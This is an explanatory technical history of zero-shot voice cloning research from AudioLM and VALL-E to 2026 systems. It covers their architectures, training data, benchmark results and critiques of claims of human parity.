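Google researchers were the first to show how well a language model could continue a voice from codec codes. In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) trained their system on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks without transcripts. When they used only the codec codes from SoundStream, the model kept the speaker's voice and the sound of the room, but the speech was often close to babble.

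AudioLM therefore adds a second kind of code, called semantic tokens. These come from a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of recordings, and they mostly capture which sounds a person is saying. AudioLM first continues the semantic tokens, which determines the content. It then generates matching codes from the codec's first four codebooks, and finally codes from the remaining eight.

Borsos and colleagues gave AudioLM three seconds of speech from people who were not in its training data and had it generate the next seven. A classifier that could recognise 291 speakers identified the right speaker in 92.6 percent of the continuations. When AudioLM received a recording's semantic tokens but not its codec codes, the figure was 3.2 percent. The voice in the continuations therefore came almost entirely from the clip's codec codes.

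Ten listeners then judged whether the last seven seconds of each recording were real or generated. Out of 1,000 judgements, 51.2 percent were correct, which is no better than guessing. Borsos and colleagues had passed the real recordings through the codec too, so listeners could not rely on traces of compression. Because AudioLM had no text input, users could not choose what the voice would say, so it was not a voice cloning tool in the usual sense.

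### How VALL-E generates speech

VALL-E adds that control by using text in place of the semantic tokens. The user supplies the clip, its transcript and the new text. The software converts both texts into phonemes, puts the transcript's phonemes first, and adds the clip's codes from the first codebook after all the phonemes. The result resembles a recording that stops partway through its script, and the model generates codes for the rest, one frame at a time, until it produces an end marker.

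Another model then predicts the codes for the remaining seven codebooks. It takes the phonemes, the clip's codes from all eight codebooks, and the new codes from the first codebook, and predicts the second codebook's codes for all frames at once. It adds these to its input, predicts the third codebook's codes, and so on up to the eighth. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished codes into audio.

Wang and colleagues write the probability of the new speech as a product with one part for each model. In slightly simplified notation:

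p(C | x, P) = ∏ₜ p(c₁(t) | c₁(1), …, c₁(t−1), P₁, x) × ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁, P, x)

C stands for all the codes of the new speech, x for the phonemes and P for the codes of the clip. P₁ stands for the clip's codes from the first codebook. The first product runs over the frames t. Each new code c₁(t) depends on the new codes before it, the clip and the text, which makes this model autoregressive like WaveNet. The second product runs over codebooks 2 to 8, and cⱼ stands for all the new codes from codebook j. Within a codebook, no frame's code depends on another's, so the model can predict them in parallel.

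This division saves a lot of computation. Ten seconds of speech contain 6,000 codes, but VALL-E needs only 750 steps for the first codebook and seven for the others. The parallel model could not generate all the codes alone, because the number of frames must be set before it runs. The autoregressive model determines the length during generation and can follow the speaking rate of the clip.

The model picks each code at random according to the predicted probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that searching for the most probable sequence could send it into an endless loop. Random sampling also means that the same text and clip give a different reading each time. For example, the voice stresses "must" in only one of two versions of "I must do something about it".

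The training data was the same audiobook collection that AudioLM used, with 60,000 hours of English speech by about 7,000 people. That is more than 70 times the 820 hours that Arık and colleagues used in 2018. Nobody had transcribed most of it, so Wang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours with reliable transcripts and used it to transcribe the rest. They accepted noisy recordings and transcription errors in exchange for a much greater variety of voices.

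In training, the autoregressive model received 10 to 20 seconds of speech at a time, with the matching phonemes, and learned to predict each code from those before it. The earlier part of each recording served as the reference for what followed, so training used no separate reference clip. Wang and colleagues compare this to GPT-3, a text model that could pick up a new task from examples in its input without further training, which researchers call in-context learning.

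### Why a continuation keeps more than the voice

In most recordings the speaker, the mood and the room stay the same throughout. A model predicting the next code in an echoing recording makes fewer mistakes if its predictions contain an echo too. The same goes for anger, a hoarse voice or a humming fridge. Training therefore rewards the model for continuing whatever is audible in the clip, whether or not it relates to the speaker's identity.

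Jia and colleagues used an encoder trained for speaker verification, which encouraged it to discard the speaker's mood and the sound of the room. VALL-E's training does nearly the opposite, rewarding the model for preserving them. At every step, VALL-E can also refer back to any moment of the clip, for example where the speaker pronounced a particular vowel, instead of relying on one averaged vector.

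When Wang and colleagues gave VALL-E clips with reverberation, its speech had reverberation too, while YourTTS produced clean speech from the same clips. VALL-E also kept the emotion of clips in which actors sounded angry, amused, disgusted or sleepy, without training on speech labelled by emotion. The evidence for both effects is a set of samples on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often VALL-E reproduced a clip's reverberation or emotion.

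*VoiceStar* (2025) reports that repeating the same clip several times in the input made the clone more similar to the original voice, even though the repetition added no information. The suggested explanation is that the model weighs the clip's codes against those it has already generated, and repetition gives the clip more weight. In a model trained only to continue recordings, repetition also made the speech less intelligible, because the model copied the repetition as a style.

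*RSE-TTS* compares continuation with compression more directly, using two versions of a small model that started from the same point and trained on the same data. One continued the codes of the clip, and the other received the clip as eight vectors, along with a conventional speaker embedding. Continuation gave a higher SIM but also more wrong words. On one English test set, for example, its SIM was 0.526 against 0.499, and its WER was 3.48 percent against 2.63 percent.

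In an earlier version of the system, the advantage in similarity appeared in the first two seconds of speech (0.594 against 0.435) and was about the same in the last two. Swapping in a different reference changed the model's predictions noticeably in the first 0.4 seconds of speech, but hardly at all after four seconds. The model seems to follow its own output, so a slight error in the voice at the start persists.

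The cloned voice can also drift. *Alania-2* describes generating speech for a long text in pieces, with each piece continuing from the end of the last. Speaker similarity (SIM) fell by 0.058 to 0.074 and the voice changed from piece to piece, so the developers went back to starting every piece from the original clip.

A compressed representation of a clip can still preserve a person's manner of speaking. The eight vectors in RSE-TTS passed on tempo even when the speaker embedding was held constant. Compared with a normal reading as the reference, a fast one made new sentences 7.0 percent shorter and a slow one made them 13.4 percent longer. What the encoder learns to keep matters at least as much as how small its output is. *IndexTTS* (2025) reports that its learned encoder captured speakers better than VALL-E's method. This conflicts with the comparison in RSE-TTS, and which method works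 better may well depend on the quality of the encoder. An encoder like the one in IndexTTS also needs no transcript of the clip and gives the language model a shorter sequence to process.

### How close the copies came

Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on LibriSpeech speakers who were not in its training data, with 3-second clips:

| | WER | SIM | Likeness (MOS) | Naturalness beside VALL-E (CMOS) |
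|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.2% | 0.754 | 4.5 | +0.17 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | 4.38 | 0 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 | 3.45 | −0.12 |

VALL-E improved on YourTTS mainly in likeness to the speaker, scoring almost a full point higher and coming within 0.12 points of real recordings, with a margin of error of 0.10. In naturalness, it beat YourTTS by only 0.12 points.

SIM gives a less flattering picture. The clones were still well short of the 0.754 that two real recordings of the same person reached. The six people who rated likeness did not know the speakers and heard one sentence from each of 40, so they could easily have missed differences that the software picked up. The SIM comparison with YourTTS may also favour VALL-E slightly. Wang and colleagues measured similarity to the clip after it had passed through EnCodec, and VALL-E's output comes from the same codec. That can hardly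 explain a gap of 0.243, and the listeners ranked the two systems in the same order. (The SIM of 0.864 that Casanova and colleagues reported for YourTTS came from another embedding network and other recordings.)

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out where the voice comes from. When the autoregressive model didn't receive the clip, speaker similarity (SIM) fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the parallel model still received it. Word error rate (WER) stayed at 5.9 percent. The first codebook, which the autoregressive model generates, therefore determines much of the voice, and the parallel model cannot correct it afterwards.

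They also tested the parallel model alone by giving it the correct first-codebook codes, taken from a real recording of the target sentence:

| Other input to the parallel model | WER | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 0.518 |
| Phonemes | 3.0% | 0.541 |
| Phonemes and clip | 2.8% | 0.732 |

The phonemes made the words intelligible, and the clip supplied most of the remaining likeness. With all its inputs, the parallel model scored 0.732 for likeness, close to the score for two real recordings. The complete system scored only about 0.58, so most of its shortfall came from the first codebook, where the autoregressive model had to generate the codes itself.

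### What a longer clip adds

On VCTK, the collection of short sentences in various accents, Wang and colleagues varied the length of the clip. These are the SIM scores for all 108 speakers:

| | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| VALL-E | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| Real speech | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |

VALL-E gained 0.102 from the longer clip and YourTTS only 0.037, which fits the idea that a single embedding soon stops improving with more audio. YourTTS had an advantage, because 97 of the speakers were in its training data. On the 11 speakers who were new to both systems, VALL-E scored 0.389, 0.380 and 0.414. This gain is smaller and less regular, though 11 people are too few to show much.

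Part of the gain probably comes from how similarity is measured. The score for real speech also rose by 0.074, even though a longer clip cannot make real speech more like the speaker. Each score compares a recording with the clip itself, and a longer clip gives the embedding network more audio to analyse.

Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, avoided this problem by comparing each clone with other passages from the speaker's recording instead of the clip itself. They cut clips at random from 400 YouTube recordings and tested them on several newer systems. Qwen3-TTS continues the clip, as VALL-E does. F5-TTS generates the whole utterance in parallel, and Chatterbox uses the clip's audio without a transcript.

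| | SIM at 3 / 5 / 10 seconds | WER at 3 / 5 / 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 / 0.604 / 0.650 | 4.31% / 4.16% / 4.01% |
| F5-TTS | 0.538 / 0.603 / 0.663 | 6.24% / 5.50% / 4.72% |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 / 0.573 / 0.622 | 2.82% / 2.77% / 2.65% |

All three models gained about 0.1 in similarity when the audio sample grew from three seconds to ten, so the benefit does not depend on one design. Accuracy also improved, most clearly for F5-TTS.

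How closely the cloned voice matches the speaker also depends on which three seconds of audio the user has. Turetzky and Adi had each system speak the same sentence from different clips of one person, several times per clip. With 3-second clips, the choice of clip accounted for 50 percent of the variation in similarity for Qwen3-TTS and 70 percent for the other two systems. Randomness in the generation accounted for the rest. With 10-second clips, the choice of clip accounted for 22 to 43 percent. A short clip may catch a person at an untypical moment, and a longer one evens this out. Using quality-rating software to choose clips did not improve similarity.

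Longer clips do not help every system. In Alania-2, the mode that continues the clip was already unusable with 20 seconds of reference audio, while the mode that works without a transcript remained stable up to 30 seconds.

In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, listeners also found the delivery better when clones were based on much longer recordings. They compared English clones with real recordings of the same sentences and rated how closely the rhythm and intonation matched. A standard system with a 10-second clip scored 3.13 out of 5, and the version built for long recordings scored 3.53 with ten minutes. Fine-tuning the standard system on each speaker's whole collection of recordings gave 3.27.

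### Skipped words and unfamiliar accents

VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and its word error rate of 5.9 percent was more than twice that of real speech. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the autoregressive model, which isn't forced to go through the phonemes in order. It has to learn from examples which phoneme comes next, and if it gets this wrong it can skip ahead or repeat a word.

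Later systems reduced the problem without removing it. VALL-E 2, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), prevents endless loops by changing how the model picks codes when it starts to repeat itself. *AlignDPO* (2026) addresses the wrong content that speech models of this type still produce, adding a term to their training that ties the audio more closely to the text. In Turetzky and Adi's tests, 3.05 percent of Qwen3-TTS outputs from 3-second clips failed badly, meaning at least half the words were wrong or the speech ran on for 25 seconds or more. Chatterbox failed 0.43 percent of the time. F5-TTS, which is not autoregressive, failed about as often as Qwen3-TTS, so generating speech in sequence cannot be the only cause.

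Poor-quality clips make such errors much more common. Alania-2 skipped 29 to 49 percent of words when the background noise in the clip was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech.

VALL-E was also weaker on accents. On VCTK, listeners rated its likeness to the speaker at 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real speech and 3.70 for YourTTS. The gap with real speech was four times as large as on LibriSpeech, and most of VALL-E's lead over YourTTS was gone. YourTTS had an advantage, however, because it had trained on 49 of the 60 speakers in this test. Listeners found VALL-E's speech as natural as the real recordings, but some of those recordings were noisy and the sentences were short. A clone of someone with an unusual accent could therefore sound natural without sounding much like them.

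Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The 60,000 hours of audiobooks contain few strong accents, and most of the speakers read in a similar style. They planned to add more data and believed that this, together with larger models, could almost solve zero-shot TTS.

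## 2023 and 2024: parallel generation and the first claims of human parity

VALL-E generates the codes of its first codebook one at a time, so a long sentence takes many steps and a wrong prediction can make it skip or repeat words. In June 2023, five months after VALL-E, researchers at Meta presented *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), which generates the whole utterance at once. Its network starts from random noise and turns it into a spectrogram over a small number of passes. A year later, both parallel systems and improved language models scored as well as real recordings in their developers' own listening tests, and some developers claimed human parity.

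### Flow matching

Voicebox learns to turn noise into speech by a method called flow matching. For each training example, the software takes the mel spectrogram of a real recording and fills a second grid of the same size with random numbers. It then mixes the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording. As t rises, every number in the grid moves in a straight line and at constant speed from its noise value to its speech value. That speed is the difference between the two values, and the network has to predict it. Training minimises the squared error

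‖v(z_t, t, c) − (speech − noise)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and c stands for the text and the reference clip.

Voicebox represents one second of speech with 8,000 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the noise is (0.5, −1) and the speech is (2.5, 3). At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (0.5, −1) + 0.25 × (2.5, 3) = (1, 0). Given (1, 0), the network should output (2, 4), the speech minus the noise.

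When the system generates new speech, there is no recording to mix in. It starts from fresh noise, obtains a direction from the network and moves a short way along it:

z at t + Δ = z_t + Δ × v(z_t, t, c)

With steps of Δ = 0.25 and a prediction of (2, 4), the noise (0.5, −1) moves to (1, 0). Three more steps with the same prediction reach (2.5, 3).

A single large step would not work, because a person could read the same sentence in many ways and pure noise does not indicate which reading to produce. Minimising squared error makes the network predict the average of them all. If two readings are equally likely, and a number in the spectrogram is 1 in one and 3 in the other, a full step from noise gives 2, which fits neither. After a short step, the mixture is a little closer to one of the readings. The next prediction is then closer to that reading too, and later steps converge on a single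 reading.

More steps give a more accurate result but take longer. Le and colleagues found that fewer than ten runs of the network could produce very good speech, though they used 32 by default.

Most of these systems also exaggerate the influence of the text and the clip, a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with them and one without, and the software combines the two:

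(1 + α) × v(with) − α × v(without)

If the network predicts 2.0 with the text and surrounding audio and 1.5 without them, and α is 0.7, the result is 1.7 × 2.0 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.35, which is further from 1.5 than 2.0 is. Le and colleagues trained the network to make both predictions by withholding the text and surrounding audio in a fifth of the training examples. Guidance doubles the computation because the network runs twice per step. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) builds the adjustment into the training target instead, so the network runs only once per step.

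### Cloning by filling a gap

Voicebox clones voices by infilling. In training, the software hides most or all of a recording, and the network fills the gap from the remaining audio and a transcript of the whole. As in VALL-E, this trains the network to match the voice, mood and background noise of the audio it receives. To clone a voice, the software places the reference clip next to an empty stretch, and the network fills that stretch using the clip, its transcript and the new text.

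Unlike VALL-E, Voicebox can use audio on both sides of a gap. It can therefore regenerate a passage spoiled by a noise, or replace a word in the middle of a real recording, which Adobe's Voco did in 2016 by cutting and pasting.

A parallel system needs the length of the speech before it starts generating. Voicebox also set the length of every phoneme in advance. For the training data, a speech recogniser called a forced aligner marked where each phoneme began and ended. For new text, a separate duration model estimated the length of each phoneme, taking into account the timing of the reference clip. Voicebox then repeated each phoneme once for every hundredth of a second it should last.

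Le and colleagues trained the English version of Voicebox on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and tested it on LibriSpeech with 3-second clips. Its word error rate was 1.9 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for VALL-E and 2.2 percent for real speech. Its SIM was 0.681, up from VALL-E's 0.580. Both SIM scores compare the clone with a version of the clip that had passed through the system's own codec or vocoder. Le and colleagues argued for using the original clip instead, which gave Voicebox 0.662 and real speech 0.754. When VALL-E continued a recording, this change lowered its score from 0.508 to 0.452. Most later papers on cloning compare with the original.

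Listeners rated Voicebox's similarity to the original speaker at 3.71, compared with 3.19 for YourTTS and 4.01 for real speech. The comparison did not include VALL-E because Microsoft had not made the model available.

Another version of Voicebox was trained on 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages. It could generate speech in any of them using a voice from a clip in any other, although its training data contained no recordings of one person switching languages. The output matched the speaker's voice somewhat less closely when the clip was in a different language. For English text, SIM was 0.535 with an English clip and 0.426 with a Portuguese one.

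### Removing the aligner and the duration model

*E2 TTS* (Eskimez, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, removed most of this machinery. The system takes ordinary letters and adds filler symbols until the text is as long as the spectrogram. One second of audio has about 94 frames, so if "good morning" lasted one second, its 12 characters, including the space, would get about 82 fillers. The network has to learn how to pronounce the letters and which frames each one belongs to. The user still has to supply the total length of the speech.

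Learning all this takes E2 TTS longer. Voicebox had a low word error rate after a tenth of its training. E2 TTS needed far more training but finished slightly ahead, at 2.0 percent against 2.2 percent on the same data. It gained more in naturalness, with a CMOS of −0.14 relative to real speech, compared with −0.78 for Voicebox. Eskimez and colleagues concluded that phoneme alignment had been the main obstacle to natural speech. This is probably because a duration model trained to minimise its average error gives every sound a typical length, which flattens the rhythm.

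Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, rebuilt E2 TTS and found that a small version trained on 945 hours of Mandarin got more than half the words wrong in 7 percent of test sentences. Neither longer training nor generating the sentences again fixed this. The failures disappeared when they removed the reference clip, which suggests that the network was mixing up information about the words with information about the sound.

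F5-TTS processes the text in a few separate layers before combining it with the audio. In small models, this and other changes to the network cut the error rate from 9.63 to 4.17 percent, with almost the same SIM. F5-TTS also estimates the length of the speech without a separate model, by scaling the clip's length by the number of characters. If a three-second clip has 40 characters, a text of 80 characters gets six seconds.

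The other improvement concerns where the system takes its steps. Chen, Niu and colleagues suspected that the early steps determine the outline of the speech and the later ones fill in detail, so they moved more of the steps towards the start:

t = 1 − cos(πu / 2)

Here u runs evenly from 0 to 1. At u = 0.5, t is only 0.29, so half of the steps fall in the first 29 percent of the path. To test the idea, they mixed a little of the reference clip's own spectrogram into the starting noise and asked for a different sentence. With evenly spaced steps, the model repeated the words of the clip. With more steps at the start, it spoke the requested sentence. The result was the same when they mixed one person's voice into the noise and supplied another's as the reference.

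Chen, Niu and colleagues trained F5-TTS on about 95,000 hours of public English and Chinese recordings, in just over a week on eight graphics processors. They released the code and the trained model, so anyone could run it.

### Speed, stability and streaming

Le and colleagues reported that Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E. Parallel generation does not guarantee such a lead, as figures from Chen, Niu and colleagues for ten seconds of speech on one graphics card show:

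| | Runs of the network per utterance | Computing time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 | One per frame or group of frames, plus seven | 0.73 s |
| E2 TTS | 64 | 0.68 s |
| Voicebox | 64 | 0.64 s |
| F5-TTS, 32 steps | 64 | 0.31 s |
| F5-TTS, 16 steps | 32 | 0.15 s |

The run counts for the parallel systems include the doubling from guidance. Each of these runs processes the entire utterance, whereas each run of a language model adds only one frame or group, so 64 parallel runs can take nearly as long as several hundred language model runs. F5-TTS was faster because it used a simpler network and needed fewer steps. Halving the number of steps raised its word error rate only from 2.42 to 2.53 percent.

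Parallel systems cannot fall into an endless loop, because they fix the length of the audio in advance. They can still produce speech that does not match the text, as E2 TTS did in Mandarin. Language models also still have this problem, and *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) proposes another remedy.

For live conversation, the delay before the first sound matters more than total speed. A language model can stream its output, passing the first codes to the decoder while it generates the rest. A parallel model has to finish all its passes before any part of the utterance is ready. F5-TTS needs 0.15 seconds of computing per second of speech, so a ten-second reply starts after 1.5 seconds. That delay doesn't matter for an audiobook, but it causes an awkward pause in a phone call unless the software splits the text into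 short pieces.

### A language model for the words, a flow model for the voice

In mid-2024 two Chinese companies combined the methods. In their systems, a language model generates a sequence of speech tokens that determines the words and much of the delivery, and a second model then turns the tokens into detailed sound in the target voice.

*Seed-TTS* (2024), a technical report from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes one such system. Its second stage is a diffusion model, which also turns noise into speech step by step but usually along less direct paths than flow matching. ByteDance says it trained the system on orders of magnitude more data than any earlier TTS system. The company redesigned the second stage to process speech in pieces. This and other changes cut the delay to 2.8 percent of the original and the computing time to 13 percent, with no clear loss in listening tests.

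Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe Alibaba's system in more detail in *CosyVoice*. They inserted a codebook of 4,096 entries partway through a speech recogniser and trained it further to recognise speech. The rest of the recogniser could then use only what the codes preserved, so the codes had to contain the words. Because recognition depends little on the speaker's voice, the codes can omit much of it. A language model generates new codes, and a flow-matching model turns them into a mel spectrogram, taking timbre and background sound from a speaker embedding and the reference clip's spectrogram.

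Du and colleagues tested this division of labour by changing only the tokens. The word error rate was 7.41 percent with tokens that another network had learned without transcripts, and 5.05 percent with tokens from the recogniser. The voice similarity score was 0.679 in both cases.

The division also helps when the clip and the text are in different languages. CosyVoice then leaves the clip's transcript and tokens out of the language model's input, so that the rhythm of the clip's language does not carry over into the new speech. The flow model still receives the clip in order to reproduce the voice.

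Voice conversion needs only the second stage of such a system, because the tokens can come from a real recording. When Seed-TTS first converted English speech, the result had a SIM of 0.491 to the target, since the tokens still carried some of the original voice. AutoVC had dealt with such leaks in 2019 by shrinking the code. ByteDance instead used Seed-TTS to generate pairs of recordings with the same words and delivery but different timbre. It then trained the second stage to rebuild one recording of each pair from the other's tokens and a sample of the first one's timbre. This taught the model to ignore the voice left in the tokens, and SIM rose to 0.753.

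### Seed-TTS-eval

ByteDance also published a test set, now known as Seed-TTS-eval. Research teams had previously tested their systems on different selections from LibriSpeech, often without saying which clips they used. The new set has 1,088 English examples and 2,020 Mandarin examples, taken from the Common Voice and DiDiSpeech collections of recordings respectively. Each example pairs a reference clip with a target recording by the same person. The system speaks the text of the target in the voice of the clip, which lasts between 3 and 20 seconds. The test also specifies which speech recognisers measure the errors and which embedding network compares the result with the clip.

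Because every example includes a genuine recording of the target sentence, the set has a human baseline. These were the results in 2024:

| | English: WER | English: SIM | Mandarin: error rate | Mandarin: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.14% | 0.730 | 1.25% | 0.750 |
| Seed-TTS | 2.25% | 0.762 | 1.12% | 0.796 |
| Seed-TTS, diffusion only | 1.73% | 0.790 | 1.18% | 0.809 |
| E2 TTS | 2.19% | 0.71 | 1.97% | 0.73 |
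| F5-TTS | 1.83% | 0.67 | 1.56% | 0.76 |
| CosyVoice | 3.39% | 0.64 | 3.10% | 0.75 |

The lower three rows come from Chen, Niu and colleagues. They measured 2.06 and 1.26 percent for the real recordings, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

Seed-TTS scored higher than real people on speaker similarity, as YourTTS had on VCTK. The human score comes from comparing two separate recordings of the same person, which can differ in delivery and surroundings, while a clone is compared with the same clip it imitates. A system may therefore beat the human score just by staying close to that clip.

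A low error rate can mislead too. *Seed-TTS* notes that when the clip has a strong accent, fewer recognition errors usually mean that the clone has lost some of that accent. When ByteDance used reinforcement learning to improve the model's scores directly, the model tended to speak more slowly and clearly and sounded less natural. The set nevertheless became the standard comparison, and *LoCA* still cited it in October 2026.

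### VALL-E 2 and human parity

In June 2024, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft said VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach human parity. It keeps VALL-E's design with two changes.

The first, repetition-aware sampling, affects how the model picks its next code. VALL-E drew from all 1,024 codes according to their probabilities, so it occasionally picked an unlikely one and produced a slurred or wrong sound. A common alternative, nucleus sampling, keeps just enough of the most probable codes to reach a set total probability. If four codes have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent and the threshold is 80 percent, only the top two remain. This avoids unlikely codes but can trap the model in a loop, for example of silence. VALL-E 2 uses nucleus sampling but checks whether the chosen code makes up more than a tenth of the last ten. If so, it draws again from all the codes. With this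 change, the word error rate on LibriSpeech fell from 3.1 to 1.5 percent, just below the 1.6 percent of real speech. Chen and colleagues retrained the old VALL-E on the same data, so the comparison is fair.

Grouped code modelling shortens the sequence by generating two, four or eight codes per step instead of one. With pairs, ten seconds of speech takes 375 steps instead of 750. Pairs worked about as well as single codes in the automatic tests, but groups of eight raised the error rate to 4.2 percent and lowered SIM from 0.643 to 0.566.

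Chen and colleagues defined parity as scoring better than real recordings on three measures: word error rate, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. They recruited 20 native speakers of American English as raters. The material was one sentence from each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. Positive CMOS values favour VALL-E 2 over the real recording:

| | Likeness: real speech | Likeness: VALL-E 2 | Likeness: VALL-E 2, codes in pairs | CMOS: VALL-E 2 | CMOS: VALL-E 2, codes in pairs |
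|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.51 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| VCTK, 3-second clip | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.47 | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| VCTK, 5-second clip | 4.53 | 4.28 | 4.14 | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| VCTK, 10-second clip | 4.74 | 3.95 | 4.26 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

On LibriSpeech, the version without grouping met the definition of human parity, so the claim there depends only on the new sampling method. The lead in naturalness was only 0.03 points, effectively a tie.

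The clones' lead in likeness was larger, but it has more to do with the real recordings than with the clones. Eskimez and colleagues also found that clones beat real speech on this measure, and they point out that some LibriSpeech readers put on different voices for the characters in a book. The reference clip may therefore be narration while the real target sentence is a character's line. In that case, a clone that keeps the clip's voice sounds more like the clip than the reader does. The software instead scored real speech higher, with a SIM of 0.779 against 0.643 for VALL-E 2.

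On VCTK, the claim holds at best for 3-second clips, where the version with paired codes equalled real speech on likeness to the speaker. With longer clips, listeners rated the real recordings higher and the clones mostly lower, perhaps because they had more of the speaker's voice for comparison. Even with 3-second clips, VALL-E 2 made more word errors than real speech (0.9 against 0.3 percent) unless it generated five versions and kept the best. The naturalness scores on VCTK are weak evidence of parity, because the original VALL-E also scored slightly above real speech there.

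Parity in this sense meant that strangers, hearing only single sentences of a few seconds read aloud, gave the clone and the real recording similar average scores. In the test of E2 TTS, which had 12 raters and 39 sentences, the best version scored −0.05. Raters preferred the clone in a third of the cases and the real recording in another third. The average was near zero because these preferences cancelled out, so it does not show that people could not tell the two apart. Nor did the raters have to decide whether a voice was real, as listeners did in later independent studies.

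The evidence for human parity is weakest for CosyVoice. Du and colleagues also wrote of parity, but they relied on automatic scores and reported no listening test. Their system's word error rate in English was 2.89 percent, compared with 2.66 percent for the original recordings. Its character error rate in Chinese was 3.82 percent, compared with 2.52 percent for the recordings.

### Seed-TTS and more expressive speech

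ByteDance ran its listening test on harder material, 100 in-house samples in English and Mandarin with accents, dialects and strong emotions. Raters heard a reference clip, then the clone and the real recording in random order, and judged which was closer to the clip in voice and expressiveness, on a scale from −2 to +2. Seed-TTS scored −0.07 in English and −0.08 in Mandarin, and ByteDance treats anything within 0.1 as a tie. Earlier systems, including VALL-E and Voicebox, had all scored below −1 in the same kind of test.

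This is better evidence than a tie on audiobook sentences, and it impressed researchers at the time. In Doubao's interview with the developers, *A Peek into the Technologies behind Seed-TTS*, one of them recalls a professor who decided to look for another research topic after hearing the samples. But ByteDance did not say how many people rated the samples, and it could not publish the samples for copyright reasons, so nobody else could repeat the test. The question put to raters also favoured the clone, because it rewarded closeness to the clip. Raters noticed that real speakers varied their delivery from sentence to sentence, while the clone kept the clip's rhythm and intonation throughout.

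*Seed-TTS* also compares clones made from clips of about 15 seconds with older text-to-speech systems that ByteDance had fine-tuned on five hours of each person's speech. For seven people with ordinary voices, ten raters preferred the clone in 47.9 percent of cases and found it more natural and expressive. The fine-tuned systems did better for three people with strong accents or exaggerated styles, which the short clips captured less well.

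ByteDance also fine-tuned Seed-TTS on one to ten hours of speech from each of five people. SIM barely changed, from 0.779 to 0.789, but listeners preferred the fine-tuned version by 0.37 points. ByteDance attributes the preference to small changes in intonation and to how each person pronounced the ends of sentences.

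## 2025 and 2026: continuous representations, reinforcement learning and downloadable models

By the end of 2024, the leading systems either generated a whole utterance in parallel or used a language model to produce codes that a second model turned into sound. Over the next two years, many developers replaced the codes with continuous numbers, and some began to train their systems directly on the scores used to evaluate them. Developers also released many of these systems for download. By mid-2026, a model that roughly matched ByteDance's unreleased Seed-TTS on the standard English test ran on one consumer graphics card.

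### What codes leave out

A codec rounds each vector to a codebook entry, and later stages can only estimate what the rounding removed. In *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that this rounding discards the fine texture of a voice. Their employer, the Chinese retailer JD.com, had built its previous system on codes and found that the codec limited how expressive the speech could be.

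Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, measured how much a coarse codebook costs. To speed up Alibaba's system, they halved the number of speech tokens per second and then tried larger codebooks. These are the results on the English part of Seed-TTS-eval:

| Tokens per second | Codebook entries | WER | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (previous system) | 6,561 | 2.57% | 0.736 |
| 12.5 | 6,561 | 3.21% | 0.616 |
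| 12.5 | 19,683 | 2.56% | 0.776 |
| 12.5 | 59,049 | 2.37% | 0.775 |

Halving the number of tokens while keeping the codebook the same size lowered similarity by 0.12. Tripling the codebook size more than reversed this drop, and tripling it again improved only the accuracy of the words. Rounding can clearly damage a voice, but a large enough codebook avoids most of the damage measurable by SIM. The largest codebook needs only about 200 bits per second, compared with 6,000 for the codes in VALL-E. This low rate is enough because the second stage of Alibaba's system takes much of the timbre directly from the reference clip.

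### From latents to sound

JoyAI-Voice 2.0 uses an encoder to compress audio into 25 vectors per second, called latents, and a decoder to rebuild the sound from them, without a codebook. JD.com took this part of the design from VoxCPM2, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. In *VoxCPM2 Technical Report*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that each VoxCPM2 latent consists of 64 numbers and covers 640 audio samples. The encoder receives 16,000 samples per second but the decoder puts out 48,000, so the decoder has to generate the highest frequencies, which are missing from the encoder's input.

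The system generates speech in patches of two latents, or 80 milliseconds. Before it generates each patch, two encoders summarise the previous one. The first comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser, and represents the speech sounds in the patch. It stays fixed during training, while the second learns to capture details that a speech recogniser leaves out, such as timbre and small changes in pitch.

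A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, adapted from the text model Qwen2.5, then receives the text and both summaries of every patch so far. It outputs a vector that describes the next patch. A smaller network, the local diffusion transformer, uses this vector, the preceding latents and a speaker embedding to turn random noise into the two new latents. It does this by flow matching, the method that Voicebox applied to whole utterances. The decoder converts the latents into sound, and the cycle repeats until a small classifier stops it.

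Ten seconds of speech take 125 of these cycles. VoxCPM2, with patches of four latents, needs about 63, whereas VALL-E needed 750 steps for its first codebook alone. Each cycle takes more computation because the diffusion network runs several times, but the network only works on a fraction of a second of audio.

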